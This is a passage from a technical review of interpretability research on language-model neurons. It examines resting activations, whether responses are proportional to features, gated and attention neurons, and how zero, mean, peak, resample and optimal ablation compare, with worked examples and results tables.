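A more direct test is to record a neuron on inputs known to lack its feature. Among these studies, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* comes closest, by comparing languages. It used 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language to select neurons whose activation distribution on one language is distinct from those on the other six. It found 2,972 in Llama 3.1 8B, including 188 for English. The table shows the selected neurons' average gate activation, SiLU(g), with the averages for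 the six non-English languages given as a range.

| Model | Neurons specific to | Average on that language | Average on the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Six non-English languages | 0.94 to 1.17 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Six non-English languages | 0.58 to 0.83 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| SmolLM3 3B | English | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | Six non-English languages | 1.59 to 3.35 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
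| Qwen3 4B | English | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The non-English neurons fit the hypothesis well. In Llama, for example, a French neuron's gate averages 1.13 on French and −0.03 on the other languages. Large positive and negative offsets can't be cancelling out to give −0.03, as they could in an average of attention neurons, because SiLU never goes below −0.28.

Labels alone don't determine the resting value of the English neurons. In Llama, their gates average 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages. If the feature is "this text is English" and it pushes the gate down, the resting value is 0.69. If the feature is "this text is not English" and it pushes the gate up, the resting value is 0.05. Both descriptions fit the data. The second seems more natural for Llama because English dominates its training text, which makes "not English" the rarer feature, but this reasoning relies on how features usually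 work rather than on a measurement.

The comparison has other limits. The method selected these neurons because they separate languages cleanly, so they may not be typical. The averages describe only the gate, not the full activation. Non-French text also contains many other features that a French neuron might respond to.

Near-empty inputs, such as the beginning-of-sequence token alone or followed by meaningless filler, would remove most of those other features. With a single token, though, every head has to put all of its attention on that token, so an attention neuron's activation is just the corresponding coordinate of that token's value vector. MLP neurons also behave unusually at the first position in models with massive activations. Adding filler avoids this, but a long run of random characters is also an unusual input, and the model may well have features for it. Pochinkov and colleagues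 used such inputs for resampling but don't report the neurons' activations on them.

A third approach is to measure a feature's strength in many inputs, fit a straight line relating the neuron's activation to that strength, and take the line's value at zero strength (the intercept). None of these studies used this approach. It would use all the data, including inputs where the feature is weak, but the intercept is sensitive to errors in measuring the feature. Suppose a neuron follows a = 0.5 + 2f, and f averages 0.4, so a averages 1.3. If half the variation in the measured f is random error, the fitted slope falls from 2 to 1, and the intercept rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The intercept also includes the average effect of every feature left out of the regression.

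Estimating the resting activation from a fitted line's intercept also requires the neuron's response to the feature to be linear. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 until the feature's strength reaches 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 2. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has an intercept of −0.25, even though the neuron rests at 0 and never goes below it.

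## Do neurons move away from rest in proportion to their features?

The MLP neurons of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models do not move away from rest in strict proportion to their features. Each of these neurons multiplies two numbers, so doubling a feature can more than quadruple the neuron's activation. The looser claim that a neuron moves further from rest as its feature gets stronger fits more of the evidence but still has exceptions. Some findings seem to contradict proportionality but show only that one neuron responds to several features, which the formula a(x) = a₀ + Σᵢ kᵢfᵢ(x) already allows.

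### What proportional response predicts

The formula predicts that doubling the strength of a feature doubles the deviation from rest that it causes, and that the deviations add when two features are present. It also predicts that a value near rest carries little information, because such a value usually means that none of the neuron's features is present.

The third prediction holds only for rare features. If a feature is present in 1% of inputs, its presence conveys 6.6 bits of information and its absence only 0.01 bits. If it is present in half of inputs, its presence and absence each convey 1 bit, so the neuron's resting value is as informative as its active one. A neuron can also be at rest because two features cancel. If k is 2 for French and −2 for legal language, a French contract leaves the neuron at a₀.

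The first prediction is hard to test because no one can read a feature's strength directly from a text. If we define the strength of "French" as whatever a French neuron measures, the prediction is true by definition. A test needs an independent measure, such as the share of French words in a paragraph. The experiments below mostly compare inputs that have a feature with inputs that lack it.

An MLP neuron's pre-activation is linear in the normalised residual stream, so each feature that is a direction in that stream adds to the pre-activation in proportion to its strength. The normalisation before this step and the activation function and gating after it cause any departures from proportionality.

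### Language neurons

Neurons that detect what sort of text the model is reading have the clearest on and off states. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over a text and trained a classifier to predict the text's label from one neuron's average. They found neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for US patents, each active almost only in its own context. The Go neuron in Pythia 1B responds to the word "return" in Go code but not to the same word in other programming languages.

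Gurnee and colleagues tested such neurons by fixing their activations at 0 on every token. Fixing one French neuron at 0 raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, and barely affected other contexts.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, chose a different "off" value. They replaced the activation of a German neuron in Pythia 70M with its average on English text, reasoning that this removes the information about the language but keeps any constant that other components may rely on. The loss on German text rose by more than 10%. The English average is a good estimate of the neuron's resting activation if English text contains nothing else that the neuron responds to. The 10% and the 8% come from different neurons and different languages, so we cannot compare them to decide between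 the two off values.

Later layers use the German neuron much like a switch. A single threshold on its activation separates German from English with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Some later neurons complete common German word sequences only when the German neuron is active. For 189 three-token sequences that Quirke and colleagues selected for this dependence, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss.

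This is consistent with proportionality, because a text is usually either German or not. A neuron that responded in exact proportion would also have two clusters of values, one around a₀ and one around a₀ + k. Only intermediate inputs, such as an English paragraph full of German names, could show how the neuron responds between those values. Such inputs do affect these neurons. The French neuron, for example, also responds to French names in text that isn't French.

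Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, makes a stronger case for switching, based on GPT-2 Small. Seven neurons in layer 11 are on (activation above 0.1) for most tokens, and an eighth is on mainly when those seven are off. The on/off states alone predict with 79.2% accuracy whether a token needs the MLP's non-linear processing, compared with 78.8% for the full activations. But activation size does carry extra information about how large the non-linear contribution is, since the full activations explain 36% of its variance and the on/off states explain 22%.

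Balogh's check of the threshold also casts doubt on the idea that the neurons have distinct on and off states. If a neuron's values formed two tight clusters, moving the threshold between them would barely change how often the neuron counted as on. The seven neurons are on for an average of 74.5% of tokens with a threshold of 0.1, 50.9% with 0.5 and 23.4% with 1.0. This suggests that their values are spread fairly evenly over the range, although the average could also look this way if each neuron had clusters in different places. The seven are also good candidates for having a non-zero resting activation, since values near zero are unusual for them.

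### One neuron, several concepts

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses texts that people have labelled by topic, sentiment or emotion, and plots a neuron's activations separately for each label. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that one layer passes to the next. It finds that the activations for each label are roughly Gaussian. In the most responsive coordinates, the distributions for different labels have different means and overlap only partly. For example, one coordinate in Llama 3.2 3B takes middle values on news stories about microprocessors. At higher values, the technology stories begin to involve business, and at lower values they begin to involve sport or world news.

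This pattern can be consistent with proportionality even though a higher value does not mean "more technology". The formula predicts it if each story has one main topic. If k is 1 for sport, 2 for technology and 3 for business, the three topics centre on a₀ + 1, a₀ + 2 and a₀ + 3, and the neuron's other features spread the values around each centre. But given these ranges, we cannot read the size of an activation as the strength of a single feature. In this example, a value of a₀ + 3 could come from ordinary business news or from an unusually strong technology feature.

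The study uses these ranges to remove a concept more selectively. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a coordinate's activations on the target concept, and intervenes only when the activation is between μ − τσ and μ + τσ, where τ sets the width of the range. Compared with masking the coordinate on every input, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 points on Llama. The benefit depends on how much the concepts' activations overlap. If two concepts have Gaussian distributions with equal standard deviations and means three standard deviations apart, a range with τ = 2.5 covers 99% of the target's activations and 31% of the other concept's. Full masking would affect all activations for both concepts.

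Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared full masking with four kinds of partial suppression in Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1. They scored each method by the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. Partial suppression did better in most cases. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, multiplies an activation x by 1 − π(x), where

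π(x) = f_target(x) / Σ_c f_c(x)

and f_c is the distribution of the neuron's activations on concept c. If all concepts are equally common, π(x) is the probability that the activation came from the target concept. An activation that is 90% likely to come from the target shrinks to a tenth of its size, and one that is equally likely to come from either of two concepts is halved. The method leaves activations alone when they are more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean. Of the methods tested, it increased perplexity the least.

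These results show that different parts of a neuron's range matter for different concepts, which is consistent with neurons moving away from rest in proportion to their features. The results may also partly reflect non-zero resting values. Full masking sets a coordinate to zero, and Fereidouni and colleagues mask coordinates with high average activations. One of the Gemma coordinates they plot lies between roughly 120 and 240 for all four news topics. Setting it to zero on every input removes a large constant as well as the differences between topics. Partial suppression avoids this on most inputs about other topics. Replacing the coordinate with its mean would remove the differences and keep the constant, but the comparison did not include this method.

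### Information in values near zero

Values near zero can carry information that a model needs. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that the English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have gates that average close to zero on English and well above zero on other languages. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages on the other languages raised the loss on English text by 1.47 on Wikipedia and by 1.87 on a second set of texts. Two older methods treat a neuron as active only when its value is positive, and ablating the English neurons they identified did no measurable damage.

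The replacement removes information and also sends later layers a false signal, because it gives the neurons the values that normally accompany a foreign language. Either way, later layers rely on the difference between a value near zero, which the neurons have on English text, and a higher one. This is consistent with proportionality, because English is common enough in the model's training text for the absence of "not English" to be informative.

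Kong and colleagues tested the negative range more directly. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how far their pre-activation distributions are from a Gaussian, measured by Wasserstein distance, and set negative pre-activations to zero in the top 1%. In the gated models they studied, this changes the gate factor SiLU(g) by at most 0.28, but the damage was large. Extending the change to the top 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and extending it to the top 5% doubled perplexity in Qwen3 8B.

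The study had two controls. One applied the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which raised perplexity far less. The other applied it to the neurons with the most Gaussian distributions, adding neurons until perplexity rose as much as in the 1% intervention. This took about 50% of the neurons in Mistral, 35% to 40% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

Kong and colleagues tested grammatical ability with two benchmarks, BLiMP and TSE. Both consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

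| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified | Top 1% | Perplexity-matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

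The 1% intervention reduced Llama and Mistral almost to chance on TSE, while the control that did equal damage to perplexity left their grammar intact. On eight benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, Llama lost more from the control (about 11 points) than from the 1% intervention (about 4). The contrast is much weaker in Qwen, whose TSE score fell by only 6 points. Its average on the same eight benchmarks fell by 2.0 points with the 1% intervention and 1.7 with the control.

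A neuron in Pythia 1.4B shows how negative pre-activations can carry information. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens with similar input vectors but very different pre-activations in this neuron. In eight of the ten most extreme pairs, both pre-activations were negative. GELU turns −3 into −0.004 and −1 into −0.159, so such tokens still produce different outputs that later layers can use, but setting both pre-activations to zero removes the difference.

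But the intervention also raises the neuron's average gate value, so some of the damage could come from a constant shift that pushes the model off-distribution. Replacing every negative gate value with that neuron's average negative value would erase the same differences without the shift, but Kong and colleagues did not test this. They reversed the sign of negative outputs in the top 2% of neurons, which raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing the sign preserves an output's magnitude but moves it twice as far as setting it to zero does, so this test does not distinguish lost information from an unfamiliar state either. The selective damage to grammar is better evidence for lost information, because a constant shift could explain it only if the parts of the model that handle grammar were unusually sensitive to that shift.

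Even the looser claim fails for neurons that use this range. As the pre-activation falls from zero, SiLU's output drops to −0.28 and then climbs back towards zero. Pre-activations of −0.34 and −3 both give about −0.142. A feature that lowers the pre-activation can therefore move the output away from zero when it is weak and back towards zero when it is strong. Small values can also matter greatly. A difference of 0.1 is large for a neuron whose output is nearly always between −0.28 and 0.

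### Neurons that multiply

Gating is a more general problem for proportionality. In a gated neuron, a = SiLU(g) · u, and SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large, so Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the neuron as approximately bilinear at high activations. In other words, the activation is roughly the product g · u. One can rewrite this product as

g · u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

which explains why large activations fall into the two regimes described earlier, positive along w_gate + w_up and negative along w_gate − w_up. Within each regime, the activation grows with the square of the input's strength along that direction.

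If a feature contributes equally to g and u, the activation is about 0.73, 3.5 and 15.7 at feature strengths of 1, 2 and 4, so each doubling of the feature multiplies the activation by more than four. The layer normalisation before the MLP dampens this growth when the feature makes up a large part of the residual stream, but the activation still isn't proportional to the feature.

Features don't add up in a gated neuron either. If one feature raises only g to 2 and another raises only u to 2, each alone leaves the activation at zero, but together they give about 3.5. This contradicts the formula, and it follows from the architecture, so no experiment is needed to show it. The activation does change in proportion to u if the gate stays near a constant value. For example, when g stays near 3, a is about 2.86u.

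The rest of Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence concerns how many features a neuron represents. They compare neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse models trained to imitate an MLP layer, by measuring how easy it is to distinguish each unit's activating examples. Neurons score about as well as transcoder features when the examples are those that activate the neuron most strongly. When the examples come from the neuron's whole activation range, its scores fall further than the transcoder's, and the examples form several coherent groups. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder feature that matches a neuron typically fires only about a third as often as the neuron. Moderate activations are therefore often responses to something other than what causes the strongest ones. As with the concept ranges, this alone is compatible with the formula.

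One neuron and its matching transcoder feature had a rank correlation of 0.86, so the neuron's activation generally rose with the feature's strength. This is weak evidence for the looser claim because the transcoder learned the feature by imitating the layer that contains the neuron, so the feature's strength is not an independent measure of anything in the text.

### Attention neurons

The original hypothesis was about attention pre-output neurons, which none of these experiments examined. The architecture is more favourable to proportionality for these neurons. If the attention weights stay fixed, each neuron is a weighted sum of value coordinates, which are linear in the normalised residual stream. Features at the attended tokens then move the neuron in proportion to their strength, and their effects add.

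But features also change the attention weights, through the softmax. Suppose a head splits its attention between an attention sink with a score of 5 and a value of 0, and a relevant token with a value of 2. When the relevant token's score is 3, 5, 7 and 9, the neuron's activation is 0.24, 1.00, 1.76 and 1.96. The activation changes quickly when the two scores are similar and levels off when the relevant token's score is much higher.

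Adding a second relevant token also has less effect than the formula predicts. If both tokens have a score of 5 and a value of 2, together they get two thirds of the attention, so the activation rises from 1.00 to 1.33 rather than to 2.00. Since the attention weights add up to one, no number of such tokens can raise the activation above 2.

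## What does replacing an activation remove, and what does it add?

Replacing a neuron's activation with a constant removes the information about the input that its variation carried to later layers. Unless the constant equals the neuron's average activation, the replacement also shifts the residual stream's average over inputs in a fixed direction. Zero ablation combines the two effects whenever a neuron's average isn't zero. For attention neurons, the size of the shift can depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model's weights.

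### The constant part of a neuron's output

A neuron's contribution to the residual stream, its activation a times its output vector w, has a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

aw = a₀w + (a − a₀)w

The constant part of the neuron's activation, a₀, acts like a bias. Adding a₀w to the layer's output bias and subtracting a₀ from the activation would leave the residual stream and every prediction unchanged.

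Zero ablation gives different results for these two versions of the model. In the original, it removes both the constant and the varying parts of the neuron's contribution. In the rewritten version, where the activation is a − a₀, it removes only the varying part. If the neuron rests at 3 and the input contains none of its features, zero ablation shifts the original model's residual stream by −3w but doesn't change the rewritten model's. Since the two versions compute the same function, we can't learn anything about what the model computes from this difference.

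Mean ablation doesn't have this problem. If μ is the neuron's average activation, mean ablation changes the residual stream by (μ − a)w. The rewriting lowers both μ and a by a₀, so the change is the same in both versions. It also lowers the replacement values in peak, resample and optimal ablation by a₀, so their effects stay the same too.

For attention neurons in a model like GPT-2, this rewriting doesn't require a new architecture. Besides the bias b_V on the value vectors, which reaches every pre-output vector in full, Li and Janson include a bias b_O on the head's output. Subtracting any vector c from b_V lowers every pre-output vector of that head by exactly c, and adding W_O c to b_O compensates for this. A head's resting vector can therefore be set to any value without changing the model's predictions, but zero ablation would give a different result for each choice of c.

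Peak ablation has a different weakness, which is that its result can depend on the choice of axes when a researcher ablates a whole head. Rotating the head's coordinates, as described earlier, also rotates its mean vector and leaves the zero vector at zero, but the vector made up of each coordinate's most common value generally doesn't rotate with them. The result of zero ablation can depend on the choice of origin, while the result of mean ablation depends on neither the axes nor the origin.

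### When zero is special

Zero has a special status in some architectures. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs zero when it is off. Subtracting a₀ from its activation would produce negative values, which a ReLU cannot output, so the rewritten network would need a different activation function. Zero is therefore a natural replacement for the activation of a ReLU neuron that is usually off.

Training with dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, can have a similar effect. Li and Janson point out that a network trained this way learns to treat a zero as missing information. Zero ablation of such a network mostly measures the loss of information. They don't recommend dropout as a remedy, though, because retraining changes the model one wanted to study. Dropout also trains a model to spread each computation over many redundant components, which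 makes it harder to tell what any one component does.

Some activations consist only of a constant part. For example, GPT-2's activations at an initial padding token are the same for every text, so they carry no information about the input, but later tokens often attend to that position. Li and Janson leave these activations untouched in all their ablations and regard the position as a structural part of the architecture. Setting these activations to zero could do a lot of damage even though it would remove no information about the input.

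Li and Janson note that some pruning methods also replace a block's output with a constant. These methods change the output from A(x) to γA(x) + β, and training pushes γ towards zero. When γ reaches zero, only β remains, which training has adjusted to keep the loss low. A single neuron can also be replaced with a constant c, which is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adding cw to the bias, where w is the neuron's output weight vector. Zero ablation sets c to 0, so it deletes the neuron without changing the bias.

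### Deletion and spoofing

Pochinkov and colleagues describe two harmful effects of ablation: it loses information and adds noise. Li and Janson describe similar effects, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes what the activation conveyed about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information. The replacement value may either cause later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or conflict with what other components convey, which can produce later activations unlike any that occurred in training.

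Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels, and one component that tells the inputs apart. Suppose the intact classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%. If an ablation only deletes the component's information, the classifier should give each label 50%. If the ablation instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label 99%. The KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) is about 0.64 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Both ablations remove the information about which input the classifier received, but the second looks about seven times as harmful.

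Pochinkov and colleagues say the added noise depends on how far the replacement is from the neuron's default value. Li and Janson instead tie spoofing to how later layers respond to the replacement. They argue that almost any change to a single neuron takes a model off-distribution, because the other neurons in the layer nearly determine that neuron's value, but that the change does harm only if later layers respond to it.

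For example, suppose that only one later neuron uses the French neuron from earlier, whose activation a rests at 0.5 and rises to 2.5 on French text. If the later neuron computes ReLU(a − 1), it outputs 0 whether a is 0.5 or 0, so zero ablation does no harm on English text, even though a is never normally 0. If the later neuron instead computes ReLU(0.3 − a), it normally outputs 0 on all text, and zero ablation makes it output 0.3 everywhere. All of this damage is spoofing, because the French neuron had no effect on the later neuron's output before the ablation.

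A common value can also give later layers false information. On French text, peak ablation sets the French neuron to 0.5, its usual value on text in other languages. Under the first account, this adds no noise because 0.5 is the default. Under the second, it may be spoofing, since later layers could respond as if the text were not French. The problem is milder if French is rare, because without the neuron's information the model would then treat the text as probably not French anyway.

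### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing as small as possible. Write M(x) for the model's normal prediction on input x and M(x; c) for its prediction when a researcher sets the component to c. The loss from the constant c is

Δ(c) = E[L(M(X; c), M(X))]

where L measures how far the new prediction is from the original one, usually by KL divergence, and E is the average over inputs X from a chosen dataset. The optimal constant c* is the value of c with the lowest Δ(c). Because L compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the correct answers, no ablation can appear to improve the model.

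Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the input. The replacement may be random, so zero, mean, peak and resample ablation all qualify. They prove that no total ablation has a lower expected loss than optimal ablation. The proof has three steps:

1. Let C be the replacement value, drawn at random from any distribution that is independent of X. A fixed constant is the special case in which C always takes the same value.
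2. Consider only the cases in which C equals some particular number c. Since C is independent of X, the inputs in these cases are still a fair sample of the dataset, so their expected loss is Δ(c).
3. The overall expected loss is therefore the average of Δ(C) over the possible values of C. An average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so this loss is at least Δ(c*).

Step 2 fails if the replacement depends on the input. The result therefore doesn't cover patching from a contrasting prompt, because a researcher chooses that prompt to match the original.

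Every total ablation of a component keeps all of its information about the input from reaching later layers, so deletion can't explain why one does more damage than another. Li and Janson therefore attribute all the damage beyond Δ(c*) to spoofing. In their measurements on GPT-2, this excess was most of the damage from earlier methods.

The theorem applies to the constant that minimizes one measure of loss on one dataset. In practice, gradient descent may stop at a constant that is good but not optimal, and the optimal constant will usually be different for another dataset.

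### When the mean is optimal

For a single neuron, it is easy to derive Li and Janson's earlier result that the mean is the optimal constant when the output is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error. Suppose that changing the activation by some amount changes the output by m times that amount, where the sensitivity m may vary between inputs but is independent of a. Replacing a with c then changes the output by m(c − a), and the expected squared change is

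E[m²] × (Var(a) + (c − μ)²)

Here Var(a), the variance of the activation, is the error from lost information and is the same for every constant c, while (c − μ)² is the added noise. Resample ablation draws c at random from the neuron's own distribution, so (c − μ)² averages Var(a) and the total error averages twice that of mean ablation.

The result changes if the sensitivity is related to the activation. The best constant is then E[m²a] / E[m²], an average activation that gives more weight to inputs on which the output is more sensitive to the neuron. Suppose the French neuron is active on 10% of texts, and the output is twice as sensitive to it on other text as on French. The best constant is about 0.55, which is much closer to the resting value of 0.5 than to the mean of 0.7, so peak ablation does less damage than mean ablation.

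### One neuron, four replacements

For the French neuron, the answer also depends on which inputs one looks at. Its activation is 0.5 on 90% of inputs and 2.5 on the other 10%, so its mean is 0.7 and its variance is 0.36. The table gives the expected squared difference between the replacement and the true activation.

| Replacement | All inputs | Resting inputs (90%) | Firing inputs (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
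| Zero | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Peak (0.5) | 0.40 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Mean (0.7) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| Resample | 0.72 | 0.40 | 3.60 |

The mean has the smallest error over all inputs, as the formula implies. On the 90% of inputs where the neuron is at rest, the mean has a small error and the peak has none. When the neuron fires, the mean has a smaller error than the peak.

Mean and peak ablation therefore suit different purposes. The mean is the better starting point for removing a neuron with the least average harm to the model's predictions, for example to make the model smaller. A researcher studying which inputs depend on the neuron's firing has a reason to prefer the peak, since it changes nothing on inputs where the neuron is at rest. If peak ablation harms predictions on some text, the neuron must have been active there, whereas mean ablation can also do a little harm where the neuron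 was at rest.

Zero ablation is poor for both purposes. More than a quarter of its total error comes from inputs on which the neuron was at rest. Resample ablation is even worse on those inputs, because one time in ten it inserts the value that signals French into a text that isn't French.

These errors measure changes to the activation, but later layers may not respond in proportion to those changes. If the only later neuron that uses this one computes ReLU(a − 1), then 0, 0.5 and 0.7 all give an output of 0, so zero, peak and mean ablation are equally harmful. The constant replacement that gives the lowest squared error in the later neuron's output is 1.15, which is neither the peak nor the mean, and the French neuron never takes that value.

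### Ablating many neurons together

Experiments often ablate many neurons at once. Pochinkov and colleagues, for instance, remove attention neurons in steps of 10% until none are left. Differences between replacement values that hardly matter for a single neuron can become very large when many neurons are ablated together.

If a researcher sets each neuron i to a constant cᵢ, the residual stream changes by

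Σᵢ (cᵢ − μᵢ)wᵢ + Σᵢ (μᵢ − aᵢ)wᵢ

The sum of the (cᵢ − μᵢ)wᵢ terms is the same on every input, so the neurons' offsets add up where their output vectors point in similar directions. The (μᵢ − aᵢ)wᵢ terms vary around zero, so they partly cancel if the neurons fire independently.

The next table gives the expected squared change in the residual stream for 100 neurons like the one above, which fire independently and have output vectors of length 1. Resampling draws a separate value for each neuron.

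| Replacement | One neuron | 100 neurons, output vectors at right angles | 100 neurons, identical output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.85 | 85 | 4,936 |
| Peak | 0.40 | 40 | 436 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 36 | 36 |
| Resample | 0.72 | 72 | 72 |

When the output vectors are identical, zero ablation shifts the stream by 100 × 0.7 = 70 on average, and the square of that shift, 4,900, makes up nearly all of its squared error. Peak ablation also does badly, because an offset of 0.2 per neuron adds up to 20 across the 100 neurons. Resampling was much worse than peak ablation for a single neuron, but here it is much better because its errors partly cancel across neurons.

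Real neurons fall between the last two columns. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, but even a slight overlap adds up across enough neurons. In the earlier example of 10,000 neurons that rest at −0.1, random output vectors gave a total offset of length 10. If every pair of output vectors had a dot product of 0.01 instead, the length would be about 100. Some overlap is likely if a model without output biases uses its neurons to supply a constant vector.

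Offsets can also cancel. If two neurons rest at 3 and have opposite output vectors of length 1, setting one of them to zero shifts the residual stream by 3, while setting both to zero doesn't shift it. More generally, Li and Janson note that ablating additional components can reduce the loss, whichever replacement one uses.

Mean ablation produces a larger error when neurons fire together. If all 100 neurons with identical output vectors respond to French, the expected squared error is 3,600 instead of 36. But that error is the loss of the French signal, which is what an ablation experiment is supposed to measure.

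### The effect of normalisation

Layer normalisation breaks the assumption that later layers respond linearly to the residual stream. Li and Janson simplify the normalisation to dividing the stream by its length, which is enough to show the problem.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, with values 8 and 6. Its length is 10, and dividing by that length gives the next layer 0.8 and 0.6. If the 8 comes entirely from the resting values of some neurons, setting those neurons to zero leaves a stream of 0 and 6, and the next layer receives 0 and 1. The second value it receives has grown by two thirds, although that coordinate is still 6 in the stream. Removing a large constant amplifies everything else the next layer receives. The effect also varies between inputs, because the same shift matters more when the stream is short.

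In other cases normalisation hides a change. If an ablation halves both coordinates, from 8 and 6 to 4 and 3, the next layer still receives 0.8 and 0.6. The change can still matter further on, because what later layers add will be larger relative to the shortened stream.

Normalisation also limits which biases can absorb the constant a₀w. The same layer's output bias can absorb it exactly, because that bias enters the residual stream at the same point. Moving a₀w into the next MLP's input bias is not exact, because the normalisation before that MLP would have scaled a₀w by a different factor on each input.

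### Could the best constant carry information?

The optimal constant is chosen to minimize the loss, so it might help the model in ways unrelated to the ablated component. Because it is the same for every input, it can convey what the inputs in the dataset have in common, but nothing about a particular input.

This matters most for a narrow dataset. If every text is French, the French neuron is always at 2.5, and its mean, its mode and a constant that does no harm are all 2.5. Replacing its activation with any of these changes nothing, so the neuron seems irrelevant to French even if the model relies on it to recognise the language. Quirke and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing a German neuron's activation with its average on English text. Li and Janson's definition averages over the task under study, so it measures only whether the component's variation within that task matters.

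Mean activations can also leak information. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position across prompts of different lengths. Only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the "mean" there was that prompt's own activation. They fixed this by pooling the later positions.

Li and Janson raise a related objection to their own method. With enough adjustable constants, optimal ablation might act like fine-tuning and get the desired behaviour from components that don't normally produce it. Ablating every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, for example, involves setting about 18,000 numbers. They reply that a constant only removes computation from the model, since it adds no new way to transform the input. They also use one constant per component rather than one per connection between components, partly because separate constants might let the model compute more.

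To test this reply, they kept a few hundred of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 connections between components and replaced the signals on all the others with optimised constants. On a task like the earlier one with Bilbo and Frodo, the loss was 0.18 when an algorithm had chosen which connections to keep, and 2.72 when the choice was random. On a task that involves completing a date, the losses were 0.03 and 0.90. The constants clearly can't produce either behaviour on their own. (The researchers cut the optimisation short in this test, but a smaller check suggested that more of it would not have helped the random selections much.)

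The test doesn't rule out that the constants convey information about the task. On the task with names, random selections had a loss of 4.53 with mean ablation, so optimising the constants reduced the loss by 40%. Less spoofing may explain this improvement, but the constants could also have made names more likely in general, which would help because the next word in this dataset is always a name.

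Some spoofing may also remain, because every possible value of a component might convey at least weak information, as Li and Janson acknowledge. If low values of a neuron signal "not French" to later layers and high values signal "French", there may be no value that signals "unknown". Any remaining spoofing raises the loss from optimal ablation above what deletion alone would cause, while constants that convey something about the task reduce it below that level.

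## Which replacement value does the least damage in experiments?

When researchers ablated half of the attention neurons in three language models, setting each neuron to its most common value did slightly less damage than setting it to its mean, which did slightly less than setting it to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the mean and zero each did several times as much damage as an optimised constant, so the most common value may also be far from the least harmful one.

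### Peak, mean and zero in attention neurons

Pochinkov and colleagues compared the three values in four models. OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B predict the next token, RoBERTa Large fills in missing tokens, and ViT Base classifies images. They picked attention neurons at random, using three random seeds, and ablated them in steps of 10% until none were left. At each step they tested the language models on 100,000 tokens of the Pile and ViT on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They also tried resampling from the three kinds of random text described earlier and, for ViT, from random pixels.

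The first table shows top-1 accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice is correct. For the language models, the resampling rows show the range across the three kinds of random text.

| Neurons ablated | Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| 50% | Peak | 44.54 ± 0.19 | 51.30 ± 0.05 | 52.55 ± 1.27 | 47.72 ± 3.58 |
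| 50% | Mean | 42.39 ± 1.84 | 49.71 ± 0.70 | 51.10 ± 1.41 | 48.65 ± 5.38 |
| 50% | Zero | 41.77 ± 2.76 | 48.03 ± 0.50 | 48.69 ± 3.75 | 48.65 ± 2.54 |
| 50% | Resampling | 25.97 to 29.90 | 17.93 to 27.01 | 16.10 to 24.83 | 39.29 |
| 90% | Peak | 12.81 ± 0.29 | 11.70 ± 0.26 | 6.37 ± 0.62 | 0.20 ± 0.00 |
| 90% | Mean | 12.59 ± 0.39 | 10.84 ± 0.32 | 10.46 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.17 |
| 90% | Zero | 11.05 ± 0.53 | 9.53 ± 0.34 | 11.20 ± 0.60 | 0.50 ± 0.37 |
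| 90% | Resampling | 5.55 to 7.35 | 1.03 to 7.41 | 2.26 to 7.55 | 0.37 |

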